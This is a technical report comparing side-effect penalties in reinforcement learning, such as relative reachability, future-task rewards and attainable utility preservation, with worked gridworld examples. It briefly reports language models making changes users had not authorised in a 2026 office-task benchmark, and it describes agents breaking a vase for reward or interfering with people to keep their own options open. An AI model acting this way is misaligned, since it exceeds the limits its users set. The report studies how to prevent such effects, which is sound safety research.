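# Goal-State Tasks and Random Rewards in Side-Effect Penalties: What Each Can Guarantee

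## How a side-effect penalty uses other tasks

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. A side effect is a change the agent causes in its surroundings that its task doesn't require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave what has become the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase of water in its path because the straight line is quicker. The robot has learned as intended, but its reward function has no term for vases. Breaking one therefore doesn't reduce the robot's reward, and saving even a little time makes it worthwhile.

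Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify every disruption in advance and set a penalty for each. Even if the designer subtracted some reward for a broken vase, the robot could still short out a socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, since the existing state of a place may reflect what people prefer. Both points support a general penalty on disruption, which the designer could reuse across jobs.

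Such a penalty must still leave room for changes that the job requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set beside the vase an agent whose task is to make an omelette, which it cannot do without breaking eggs. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, later defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. The vase meets that definition and the eggs do not, although both are broken for good. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much reward it carried. Krakovna and colleagues therefore used a penalty that the agent can outbid:

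total reward = task reward − β · penalty

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Walking around the vase takes only a few extra steps, so a moderate β is enough to make the agent take the detour. The omelette brings a large reward that the agent can get in no other way, so the agent still makes it under the same β. Both outcomes depend on the sizes of the rewards and penalties. If the shortcut past the vase were valuable enough, the agent would take it despite the penalty.

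More capable systems still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The model made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting. On unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. To score the runs, the researchers had to list the changes the user had permitted for each task. The penalties examined here are meant to limit side effects without such a list.

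### Why ability at other tasks measures damage

The most direct way to penalize change is to measure the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent under this penalty would resist all change, including the actions of other people. Comparing the present state with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive removes much of that difficulty, but any distance still depends on how one describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant part of the room or as constantly changing.

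Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Once the vase is broken, the agent can no longer put flowers in it. If nobody would ever use the room again, breaking the vase would not matter. On this view, a side effect does damage by reducing the agent's ability to do other tasks, and the fan's motion counts only to the extent that it changes what the agent could do later.

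A penalty that covers many tasks can also increase with the amount of damage, because each additional broken vase can make more of those tasks impossible. A penalty based only on whether the agent can restore the starting state reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so breaking ninety-nine more doesn't increase it.

### States, rewards and optimal values

The usual model for such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state is a full description of the agent's world at one moment. For the robot, it includes where the robot stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action.

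A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The discount factor makes later reward count for less: a reward that arrives after t steps enters the total multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.90. The value of a state s under policy π and reward r is the expected discounted total from there onwards,

V_r^π(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following π,

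and the optimal value is the largest that any policy can achieve:

V_r(s) = max over π of V_r^π(s).

The subscript r in V_r(s) identifies the reward function, which can be replaced while the states and transition probabilities stay fixed. V_r(s) measures the agent's ability to pursue r from state s, as the expected result if it dropped its current task there and pursued r as well as possible, whether or not anyone ever asks it to.

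This report refers to two kinds of reward function. A goal indicator gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 otherwise, so there is one for each state of the world. A dense random reward gives every state its own random number, for example drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so an agent pursuing it has something to gain or lose wherever it goes.

### The common form

Let s be the current state and b the baseline state, the state the world would be in by default, usually had the agent done nothing. Let D be the task distribution, the probabilities with which the penalty weighs the tasks it covers. The penalties then share one form:

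penalty(s; b) = combine, over tasks r drawn from D, the numbers f(V_r(b) − V_r(s))

The penalty depends on how well the agent could do on each task r from the baseline state b and from the current state s. The difference V_r(b) − V_r(s) is positive when the agent has lost ability on that task. The function f turns each difference into a penalty for that task, and a combining rule turns these penalties into a single number. If the rule is an average with weights D(r), the overall penalty is the sum over r of D(r) · f(V_r(b) − V_r(s)).

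The form comes from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, which named weighted sums of this kind "value-difference measures". Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) adopted the form in their review of the field, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They divided a penalty into its baseline, its measure of deviation and its overall scale, which β sets above. The version used here also splits the measure of deviation into parts and allows a maximum instead of a sum. The tasks, the baseline, the function f and the combining rule can then vary independently.

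A robot has ten equally likely future tasks, each worth 0.9 from the baseline state, and exactly one of them needs the vase. If the robot breaks the vase, the value of that task falls from 0.9 to 0 and the value of the other nine doesn't change. If f leaves losses unchanged, the average penalty over the ten tasks is 0.09 and the largest is 0.9.

Existing proposals differ most visibly in their choice of tasks. Krakovna and colleagues' penalties, relative reachability and the future-task reward, use goal indicators. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses a finite set of auxiliary rewards, often dense random ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation from optimal values to arbitrary scoring functions.

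The task distribution can also reflect human preferences. Asked on AXRP whether a penalty could be useful and yet independent of what people want, Krakovna thought it probably could not. The example discussed was an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds unless the water is special in some way, and the agent cannot tell whether somebody might mind without information about what people care about. Krakovna suggested that the weights on different options could carry some of that information. A uniform distribution over tasks is therefore a substantive choice too, since it gives every task the same importance.

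In the penalties above, V_r is what the agent itself could achieve. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the agent a probability distribution over value functions that may belong to other people or machines in the same environment. The arithmetic is similar, but if the agent locks away a tool for its own use, that now counts as a loss to everyone else who needed it.

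The baseline determines which changes the penalty attributes to the agent. In a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, the starting state and the result of doing nothing are the same baseline. They differ when people or natural processes also change the room.

The truncated difference, f(d) = max(d, 0), counts only losses. The absolute difference, f(d) = |d|, also counts gains, so an agent is penalized for becoming more able as well as for becoming less able. With the unmodified difference, f(d) = d, a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another when the differences are averaged.

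That plain difference has a derivation behind it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, modelled a human who knows the true reward function and an assistant who does not. At every step there is a fixed probability p that the human reveals it, and until then the assistant can learn nothing about it. They proved that the assistant does best, while it waits, by maximising the average of the candidate rewards minus

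p/(1 − p) · (the average over r of V_r(b) − V_r(s)),

where the baseline comes from following some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. (If chance affects where that policy leads, V_r(b) is an expected value.) This is the common form with f(d) = d and averaging. It also gives β a meaning. If the human has a one-in-ten chance of speaking up at each step, the weight is about 0.11; if the chance is one in two, the weight is 1. The model is a simplified one, in which the human communicates the whole reward function at once and otherwise has no effect on the world. But it makes clear what D would have to be for the penalty to be the right one, namely the assistant's actual uncertainty about what the human wants.

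The last part, the way of combining, has received less attention, and nearly all of the proposals use an average. Besides the expected value over their distribution, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues considered rewarding the agent according to the lowest value that any value function with non-zero probability assigns to the final state, which they thought might help to avoid rare disasters. However, a task that was hopeless from the beginning would set that minimum whatever the agent did. The comparison below uses the worst-case loss, which is the largest drop in optimal value from b to s over every reward function in a stated class. Such a task adds no loss to this measure.

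### Two open questions about the form

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they expected goal indicators to cover the rewards that matter, because a complex task can often be decomposed into simple ones. For example, if the agent leaves two vases intact, it can also do a job that needs both. This is plausible for many errands, but it is less obviously true of a reward function that assigns a different reward to each of a thousand states. The best policy may then be to keep moving among several states, which no single goal state can represent. Turner and colleagues' 2022 derivation does not settle whether goal indicators are sufficient, because it holds for a very wide range of task distributions. They noted that the future-task reward is approximately the special case in which D is uniform over goal indicators. Whether that case protects an agent's ability to pursue other rewards has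 to be shown separately.

It matters whether the penalty averages the losses or takes the largest. In the example of the ten tasks, suppose the designer adds ninety more that have nothing to do with the vase. The average loss from breaking it falls from 0.09 to 0.009, while the largest loss stays at 0.9. If people turn out to want the task with the flowers, they have lost just as much as before. The average can therefore be small even when the loss on one task is total. A small worst-case loss rules that out for every reward in the class over which the maximum is taken, so the guarantee depends on what that class contains.

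### The test worlds

Most of the experiments on these penalties use gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a grid. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of them in which the agent sees one reward function, while a hidden performance function scores what the designer wanted. They regarded such environments as minimal checks, because a method that fails there is unlikely to behave safely anywhere more complicated. Three of these gridworlds come up repeatedly below.

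In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent can avoid breaking it by taking a longer path around. (The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues uses the same name for a different world, in which a conveyor belt carries the vase.)

In Box, an environment from Leike and colleagues' suite, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer path pushes it sideways to a spot where the agent can still move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35 for the shortest path, and 43 for both on the longer path.

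In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, while the agent must reach an unrelated goal. This world tests for interference, which here means taking the dish off the belt only because the agent could do fewer things later if the person ate the sushi.

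## Penalties built from goal states

Relative reachability and the future-task reward both rest on one quantity, the reachability R(x;y) of a state y from a state x. This is the optimal value, from x, of the goal indicator for y, so each step of the journey multiplies the reward of 1 by γ. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues defined it as

R(x;y) = max over π of E[ γ^N ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. If π never gets there, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state three steps away has about 0.73, and the state the agent already occupies has 1.

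An algorithm can compute these values without comparing whole journeys, because they obey a recursion:

R(y;y) = 1, and for x ≠ y,
R(x;y) = γ · max over a of [ the sum over z of P(z | x, a) · R(z;y) ].

From any state other than y, reachability is therefore γ times the expected reachability of the next state, if the agent takes the best action. In the 2018 paper's gridworld experiments, the agent learned reachability values as it explored. At first it treated every state as unreachable from every other. Whenever it observed a move from one state to the next, it updated the reachability of each pair of states that the move could connect. This method assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes.

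With γ = 1, R(x;y) is the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches y, however many steps that takes. Krakovna and colleagues proved that discounted reachability approaches this probability as γ approaches 1. Suppose a robot can glue a broken vase, and each attempt takes one step and works half the time. If the robot can keep trying, it will succeed eventually, so the undiscounted reachability of the mended vase is 1. The discounted value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.82. If a failed attempt ruins the vase for good, the undiscounted value is 0.5 and the discounted value is 0.45.

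Undiscounted reachability therefore ignores any damage the agent is certain to be able to repair. Krakovna explained on AXRP that discounting changes this, because states with an intact vase take longer to reach if the agent breaks the vase and mends it than if it walks around it. But discounting accounts only for time. A state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 even if that step would bring a large negative reward, and the 2018 paper suggested adding a term for such rewards.

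### Relative reachability

Relative reachability (RR) compares how easily the agent can reach each state from the current state s and from the baseline state b:

RR(s;b) = (1/|S|) · the sum over all y in S of max( R(b;y) − R(s;y), 0 ),

where |S| is the number of states. In terms of the common form, the tasks are goal indicators, the task distribution is uniform, f is the truncated difference and the combining rule is an average. The penalty is 0 when every state is at least as easy to reach from s as from b.

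In a deterministic world without discounting, each term of the sum is either 0 or 1, so Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, described the penalty as the number of states the agent has made unreachable. The formula divides this number by the total number of states. The 2018 paper uses the example of a world containing only two vases, which has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken, so RR is 2/4. Breaking both vases raises RR to 3/4, even though the starting state was already unreachable after the first was broken.

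RR compares reachability state by state, so gaining access to one state cannot make up for losing access to another. Suppose only the second vase would be broken in the baseline state, but the agent's actions have left only the first one broken. Two states are reachable either way, so a measure that counted reachable states would show no change. RR is 1/4, because the agent has lost access to one state and the truncated difference ignores the one it gained. Krakovna and colleagues raised the problem that an agent can destroy one option and create another without reducing its empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much control its actions give it over the future.

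RR still misses any effect that leaves every state as easy to reach as before. Krakovna acknowledged that people might care about some such effects, and left open how to combine RR with other considerations.

### A world with four states

A room with one vase is enough to show every term of the penalty. The agent is on the left or the right, and the vase is intact or broken, so there are four states. The agent can stay put, cross safely, or cross by a shortcut that permanently breaks the vase. Both crossings work in either direction and take one step, so any advantage of the shortcut has to come from the task reward. Making the safe route longer would require more states.

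The agent begins on the left with the vase intact. This is also the baseline state, since nothing changes if the agent does nothing. With γ = 0.9, both states on the right have a reachability of 0.9 from this state. The state with the agent on the left and the vase broken has a reachability of 0.81, because the agent must take the shortcut and then come back.

| Goal state | R from the baseline | R after the shortcut | Loss from the shortcut | R after the safe crossing | Loss from the safe crossing |
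|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| right, intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| left, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| right, broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The penalties are

RR after the shortcut = (1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.475,
RR after the safe crossing = (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.0475.

The penalty for the shortcut is ten times the penalty for the safe crossing. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two intact states, which the agent can never reach again after the shortcut. The safe crossing does no damage, but it still receives a penalty because the agent is now one step away from where it started. Without discounting, the penalties would be 0.5 for the shortcut and 0 for the safe crossing.

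If the penalty applies only once, on arrival, taking the shortcut adds 0.4275β to the agent's penalty. With β = 1, the agent would give up an extra reward of 0.3 to keep the vase intact, but it would break the vase for an extra 0.5.

### The future-task reward

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues reached almost the same quantity by arguing that side effects matter because of later tasks. They modelled these tasks as a single unknown task that the agent must begin from whatever state it has left behind. They set the probability of task i, F(i), to 1/|S|, so that every state is equally likely to be the goal.

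Each future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal state and then ends, so its optimal value from s is the reachability of that goal. The agent's average ability at future tasks is therefore

A(s) = (1/|S|) · the sum over all y in S of R(s;y),

and in each state the agent receives a bonus of

β · c(s) · A(s), where c(s) = 1 if the current task ends in s, and c(s) = 1 − γ otherwise.

The factor 1 − γ comes from a second reading of the discount factor. γ can stand for the probability that the task continues after each step, rather than for how much less later rewards count. The task then ends at any given step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, there is a one-in-ten chance that the current task ends in the agent's current state and the future task begins there. The bonus for that step is β times this probability times the agent's ability in that state.

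Over a whole run, these chances add up to 1. If the agent would finish the current task after K steps, the task ends early with probability 1 − γ^K, and the agent reaches the final state with probability γ^K. The total discounted bonus is therefore β times the agent's expected ability at the moment the future task begins. The 2018 penalty instead subtracts the full β · RR at every step. After irreversible damage, the penalty continues until the episode ends, which gives the agent an additional reason to finish quickly.

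An agent can estimate the bonus by simulation. In each state s that it visits, it goes through the following steps:

1. Draw a goal state at random from F.
2. Simulate the best policy for reaching that goal, starting from s.
3. If the simulated agent arrives after n steps, record γ^n. If it has not arrived within a fixed number of steps, record 0.
4. Repeat this for a set number of draws and average the results.
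5. Multiply the average by β and by c(s), and add it to the reward for the current task.
6. Stop if the current task ends in s. Otherwise, take the next real action and start again.

In step 3, n counts from the start of the simulated task, as in the paper's equations. The published pseudocode instead starts n at the current time step, which would make the same ability worth less later in the episode. With n counted from the start of the task, the average in step 4 approaches A(s) as the number of draws increases. An agent that already knows the optimal values can skip the simulation, and a neural network can estimate them when there are too many states to list.

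In the four-state world, suppose the current task ends when the agent arrives on the right, so c(s) = 1. After the shortcut, the four possible goals give 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, so the agent's average ability is 0.475. (The RR penalty for the shortcut is also 0.475, but this is a coincidence.) After the safe crossing, the goals give 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which average 0.9025. The bonus is therefore 0.4275β smaller after the shortcut, the same difference that RR produced.

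The two methods agree here even though A(s) also counts gains. Each crossing brings the agent closer to two states, by 0.1 and 0.09. These gains are the same for each crossing, so subtracting one bonus from the other cancels them. In general, the bonus depends only on what the agent can do now, regardless of why. An agent could therefore earn a larger bonus by preventing other people from using things up, which is why Krakovna and colleagues added a version with a baseline.

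### The starting state as the only goal

If F gives all its probability to the starting state s₀, the average has only one term and the bonus becomes β · c(s) · R(s;s₀). Krakovna and colleagues identified this as the reversibility reward, a bonus for remaining able to return to the starting state. In the four-state world, R(s;s₀) is 0.9 after the safe crossing and 0 after the shortcut, so this single goal is enough to protect the vase. When the baseline b is also the starting state, the unreachability penalty, 1 − R(s;b), makes the same comparison, with a value of 0.1 after the safe crossing and 1 after the shortcut.

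The single goal stops deterring side effects after the first irreversible change, even if the task requires that change. The 2020 paper points out that a cook would get the same reversibility reward for setting the kitchen on fire as for breaking an egg. A uniform distribution over goals still includes all the states in which the kitchen is intact, and the agent loses the ability to reach them only if it starts the fire.

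For the reversibility reward, Krakovna and colleagues cite *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), whose method was designed to let robots practise without a person having to put everything back between attempts. The agent learns one policy for the task and another for resetting the environment. Before each action, the system checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. The value was not originally used as a reward for the main task. When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, it estimates the probability that the reset will succeed.

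In a small gridworld, Eysenbach and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.4 and reduced the number of manual resets by 78%, without making the agent take more steps to solve the task. A threshold blocks an action however much reward it would bring. Krakovna and colleagues used the ability to return as a bonus, so the agent can forgo the bonus when the task reward is large enough. The targets also differ slightly, because Eysenbach and colleagues rewarded the reset policy for reaching any state that resembled a usual starting state, such as standing upright, rather than one exact state.

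Because the starting state is one of the possible goals, Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the uniform future-task reward penalizes every side effect that the reversibility reward penalizes. But the future-task reward averages over all possible goals, so the starting state has a weight of only 1/|S|. In a world with 10,000 states, losing access to the starting state alone would reduce the average by at most 0.0001, and β would have to be very large for this to affect the agent's behaviour.

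### The case for goal states, and their weights

Krakovna and colleagues assumed that future tasks have goal states, but they allowed the current task to have any reward function. They made this assumption because they expected simple goals to cover a wide variety of future tasks, either directly or after being broken into parts, and because it simplified their proofs. Their formulas use the number of steps needed to complete a task, which is undefined for a reward function without a goal.

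The 2018 paper observed that people often value the reachability of some states much more than others, and proposed giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. The 2020 paper made a similar suggestion about learning F. In the four-state world, suppose each intact state has a weight of 0.4 and each broken state a weight of 0.1, instead of 0.25 for all four. RR after the shortcut then rises from 0.475 to 0.76, while RR after the safe crossing rises only from 0.0475 to 0.049.

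Krakovna said on AXRP that she was unsure whether such weights would be necessary in practice. If the agent described the world only in terms of features that matter to people, equal weights on the resulting states might be enough. She wanted this description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. Human preferences would then affect the penalty through the choice of states.

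### Reaching a state once or staying there

A goal indicator for state y rewards the agent once, and the task then ends. An ordinary reward function with a 1 at y and a 0 everywhere else rewards the agent at every step it spends in y. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) makes a similar distinction between two ways of describing where a policy leads. The successor representation adds up all future visits to a state, with discounting, while the first-occupancy representation counts only the first arrival.

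The two rewards produce numbers on different scales. An agent that stays in y forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Multiplying by 1 − γ puts the total between 0 and 1. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) interprets the rescaled quantity as the expected proportion of time spent in a region, with earlier visits counting for more.

After this rescaling, the two rewards give the same return whenever the agent can stay in y after arriving. If it arrives after N steps and stays, it collects γ^N/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ gives γ^N, the same as for reaching y once. An appendix to the 2018 paper states that the two versions are equivalent. Its proof counts a reward at every step after arrival, so it applies only when the agent can stay. The four-state world meets this condition.

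Many states do not last. In Sushi, for example, a state in which the dish is on a particular square of the moving belt ends after one step. If that state can never recur, an agent in it collects a total reward of 1, which is 0.1 after rescaling with γ = 0.9, whereas the state's reachability is 1. If the agent could be in the state every second step, the rescaled value would be 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53.

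There is a simple relation between the two rewards even then. The agent collects nothing before it arrives in y, and from that point on it can do as well as any agent that starts there. With V_y for the optimal value when y pays at every step, this gives

(1 − γ) · V_y(x) = k_y · R(x;y), where k_y = (1 − γ) · V_y(y).

The factor k_y lies between 1 − γ and 1 and does not depend on where the agent starts. Using the rescaled every-step reward in RR is therefore equivalent to weighting each state y by k_y. Both versions register a loss on the same states. But with γ = 0.9, the every-step version gives a state the agent can stay in forever ten times the weight of one it must leave after a single step and can never return to.

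## Penalties built from random rewards

A dense random reward pays something in every state, so an agent pursuing it never finishes. In 2019, Turner and colleagues built attainable utility preservation (AUP) on rewards of this kind. They scored actions with the optimal action value

Q_r(s,a) = r(s) + γ · the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V_r(s′),

which is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues r as well as possible. The designer supplies n auxiliary rewards, r₁ to r_n, and names one action, written ∅, that does nothing. The penalty for an action is

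penalty(s,a) = the sum over i of | Q_{r_i}(s,a) − Q_{r_i}(s,∅) |.

Both action values include r_i(s), so it cancels. Each difference is then γ times the gap in optimal value between the state the action leads to and the state that doing nothing leads to. This penalty has the common form, but it uses the absolute difference instead of the truncated one, and its baseline restarts from the agent's current state at every step.

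### The scaling term

The size of an optimal value is partly arbitrary. If the designer doubles every number in a reward function, its optimal values double too, but the same policies remain best. Turner and colleagues therefore divided the penalty by the agent's total ability at the auxiliary rewards if it does nothing:

scale(s) = the sum over i of Q_{r_i}(s,∅),

AUP reward(s,a) = task reward(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a) / scale(s).

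The weight λ has the same role as β. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards now leaves the penalty unchanged. The number of rewards, n, also cancels because both sums run over the same rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward still changes the penalty. It increases the scale but not the differences, so rewards drawn between 1 and 2 would give a weaker penalty than rewards drawn between 0 and 1, although the best policies are the same. The paper offers an alternative that avoids this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. Turner and colleagues proved that neither kind of change affects this ratio.

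The scaling also gives λ a fixed reference point. In most of the paper's gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so every auxiliary action value for that last move is 0. The unscaled penalty then equals the scale, their ratio is 1, and a goal worth 1 yields a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this net reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task. The default λ was 0.67.

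In their 2022 paper on delayed specification, Turner and colleagues used a simpler version that divides the penalty by n and has no scaling term, so values of λ from the two papers are not comparable.

### When the agent draws its tasks

For each auxiliary reward, the experiments drew a separate number for each state, uniformly between 0 and 1. The 2019 experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, and the 2022 experiments used 20. The 2019 experiments drew the rewards once per trial of 6,000 training episodes. The agent explored at random for the first 4,000 episodes because it had to learn the action values of all 30 rewards from experience. After every move, it updated these values and those for the AUP reward.

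AUP draws its random rewards once, at the start, so any quirks in that draw affect the penalty for the whole run. Two agents in the same room can end up with different penalties for the same action because they drew different rewards. The future-task algorithm of Krakovna and colleagues draws new goal states at every time step, so the noise in its estimates averages out over a long run.

How different they can be depends on n. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treated the AUP penalty as a sample estimate of the average absolute difference over all rewards in D. If optimal values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate for a given state and action misses the true average by ε or more is at most

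2 · exp(−2nε²).

With 30 rewards, this bound guarantees an error below about 0.25 with 95% probability. Getting the error below 0.1 with the same probability takes 185 rewards. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which is the main attraction of sampling. It is also conservative, and far fewer rewards were enough to prevent side effects in the gridworlds. But it applies only to the average, not to the loss on any single reward, however large n is.

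### Two draws in the vase world

The four-state vase world shows how much results can differ between random draws of the reward function. The agent again starts on the left with the vase intact, and γ is 0.9, but each reward function now applies at every step.

| State | First draw | Optimal value | Second draw | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, intact | 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| right, intact | 0.9 | 9 | 0.3 | 8.13 |
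| left, broken | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| right, broken | 0.3 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 9 |

In the first draw, the best state is on the right with the vase intact. From the start, the agent collects 0.2, crosses safely and then collects 0.9 forever, for a value of 0.2 + 0.9 · 9 = 8.3. If it takes the shortcut, the best state it can still reach gives a reward of 0.6, and the value falls to 5.7.

In the second draw, the best state is on the right with the vase broken. Taking the shortcut breaks the vase and brings the agent there, so the agent's value under this reward rises from 8.3 to 9.

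Multiplying the differences by γ gives AUP's terms for the shortcut, 2.34 from the first draw and 0.63 from the second. Their sum divided by the scale, 15.34, is 0.19. The terms for the safe crossing are 0.63 and 0.153, which give a ratio of 0.051. With these two draws, the penalty for the shortcut is nearly four times the penalty for the safe crossing, whereas under relative reachability it was ten times as large.

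Two draws could be unrepresentative, but this world is small enough to average over all possible draws. The average optimal value is 7.64 from the start, 7.64 after the safe crossing and 6.5 after the shortcut. The last figure is the sum of 0.5, the average reward for the first step, and nine times 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two uniform random numbers. Breaking the vase therefore reduces the agent's average ability to earn dense random rewards by 15%. For goal indicators, the average fell by 47%, from 0.9025 to 0.475.

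The two figures differ because an agent with a dense reward can usually get almost as much reward from another state if the best one becomes unreachable, whereas a goal indicator gives no reward in any state except the goal.

The difference grows with the size of the world. Suppose a patient agent can reach any of 1,000 states and stay there, and an accident cuts off half of them. Its average ability at goal indicators falls by half, but under uniform random rewards, the expected best reward within reach falls only from 0.999 to 0.998. A penalty on the average loss would be tiny, and dividing by the scale would not help because the scale is also close to its maximum. The agent might still avoid the accident if doing so meant giving up almost no reward.

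### Why arbitrary rewards might protect the right one

Turner and colleagues argued in 2019 that an action that changes an agent's ability to achieve one objective tends to change its ability to achieve others. This argument doesn't require anyone to care about the random numbers attached to states. They imagined a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong reward function and will correct it later. If the robot breaks an expensive machine, it becomes less able to achieve every objective that needs the machine, and if it spills paint, it becomes less able to achieve every objective that needs a clean floor. The correct objective is probably among those affected. So if the robot avoids actions that change its ability to achieve many arbitrary objectives, it will tend to keep its ability to achieve the correct one, even though the correct one is not in the auxiliary set.

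This depends on the empirical claim that the optimal values of different reward functions are correlated across states. In support, Turner and colleagues offered everyday examples, such as a hiker who cannot get to the airport as quickly, and noted that a handful of random rewards was enough in their experiments. Turner, who led both papers, said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation at the time, only the intuition that an agent that dies can pursue neither of two goals, while one that becomes faster can probably pursue both better.

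Part of an explanation is that breaking the vase can lower the value of a reward by much more than it can raise it. An agent that has not yet broken the vase can still do so, with one step's delay, for any reward that favours it. Therefore V_r(start) is at least γ · V_r(broken), and when rewards lie between 0 and 1, breaking the vase can raise the value of any reward by at most 1. The loss can come close to 10 with γ = 0.9, and close to 250 with the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Random rewards that favour a broken vase thus contribute small terms, while some of those that favour an intact one contribute very large terms.

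Turner proved a related result for reversible moves. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their optimal values differ by at most 1 under any reward between 0 and 1. Reversible movement, such as walking around, therefore incurs only a small penalty, no matter how heavily the agent weights future rewards.

The AXRP interview also describes the theoretical work that followed. When an agent must choose between two separate sets of outcomes, and one set is larger in a precise sense, most reward functions make the larger set the optimal choice. This supports the idea that closing off options is bad for most rewards. But people don't write reward functions at random, and a designer can't tell from this result whether theirs is among the majority. The correlation argument is best read as a reason to expect protection on average.

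### The delayed-specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli justified the average more exactly in 2022. Their delayed-specification game is the model behind the plain difference. In the game, a human reveals the true reward with probability p at each step. The assistant knows the distribution D from which that reward comes and must decide how to act while it waits. In one of their examples, a driver with no passenger yet does well to wait near many likely customers.

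Write r̄(s) for the average reward in s over D, and V_D(s) for the average optimal value. The paper's Theorem 2.9 states that the assistant waits optimally if it follows an optimal policy for the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · r̄(s) + p · V_D(s),

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ in place of γ.

The proof is mostly a matter of collecting terms. If the human reveals the reward at step t, the assistant has collected r̄ on average at every step before t, and from step t on it can expect V_D(s_t), discounted by γ^t. The chance that it is still waiting after step i is (1 − p)^i, so r̄(s_i) enters the total with weight (1 − p)^i · γ^i. The chance that the reveal comes exactly at step i is (1 − p)^(i−1) · p, so V_D(s_i) enters with weight (1 − p)^(i−1) · p · γ^i. Multiplying everything by 1 − p leaves the same factor, ((1 − p)γ)^i, in front of both terms, and what it multiplies is R′(s_i). (The terms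 for the starting state are the same for every policy and don't affect the choice.)

Dividing R′ by 1 − p gives r̄(s) + p/(1 − p) · V_D(s). Subtracting the average value a passive agent would have had at the same step turns this into the penalty given earlier. The subtraction changes no decision, because the assistant cannot influence the amount subtracted.

Because the probability p is constant, the assistant's expected remaining wait is the same however long it has already waited, so its best action depends only on the current state. Turner and colleagues also argued that if the designer knows only that a correction will take t steps on average, the distribution that assumes least beyond that has a constant p of 1/t. Problems with hidden information are in general extremely hard to solve, but this one reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

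In the vase world, let D be the uniform dense rewards and let p be 0.1. Then r̄ is 0.5 everywhere, and R′ is 0.45 + 0.764 = 1.21 at the start but 0.45 + 0.65 = 1.10 after the shortcut. So until the human speaks, the assistant has a reason at every step to leave the vase alone.

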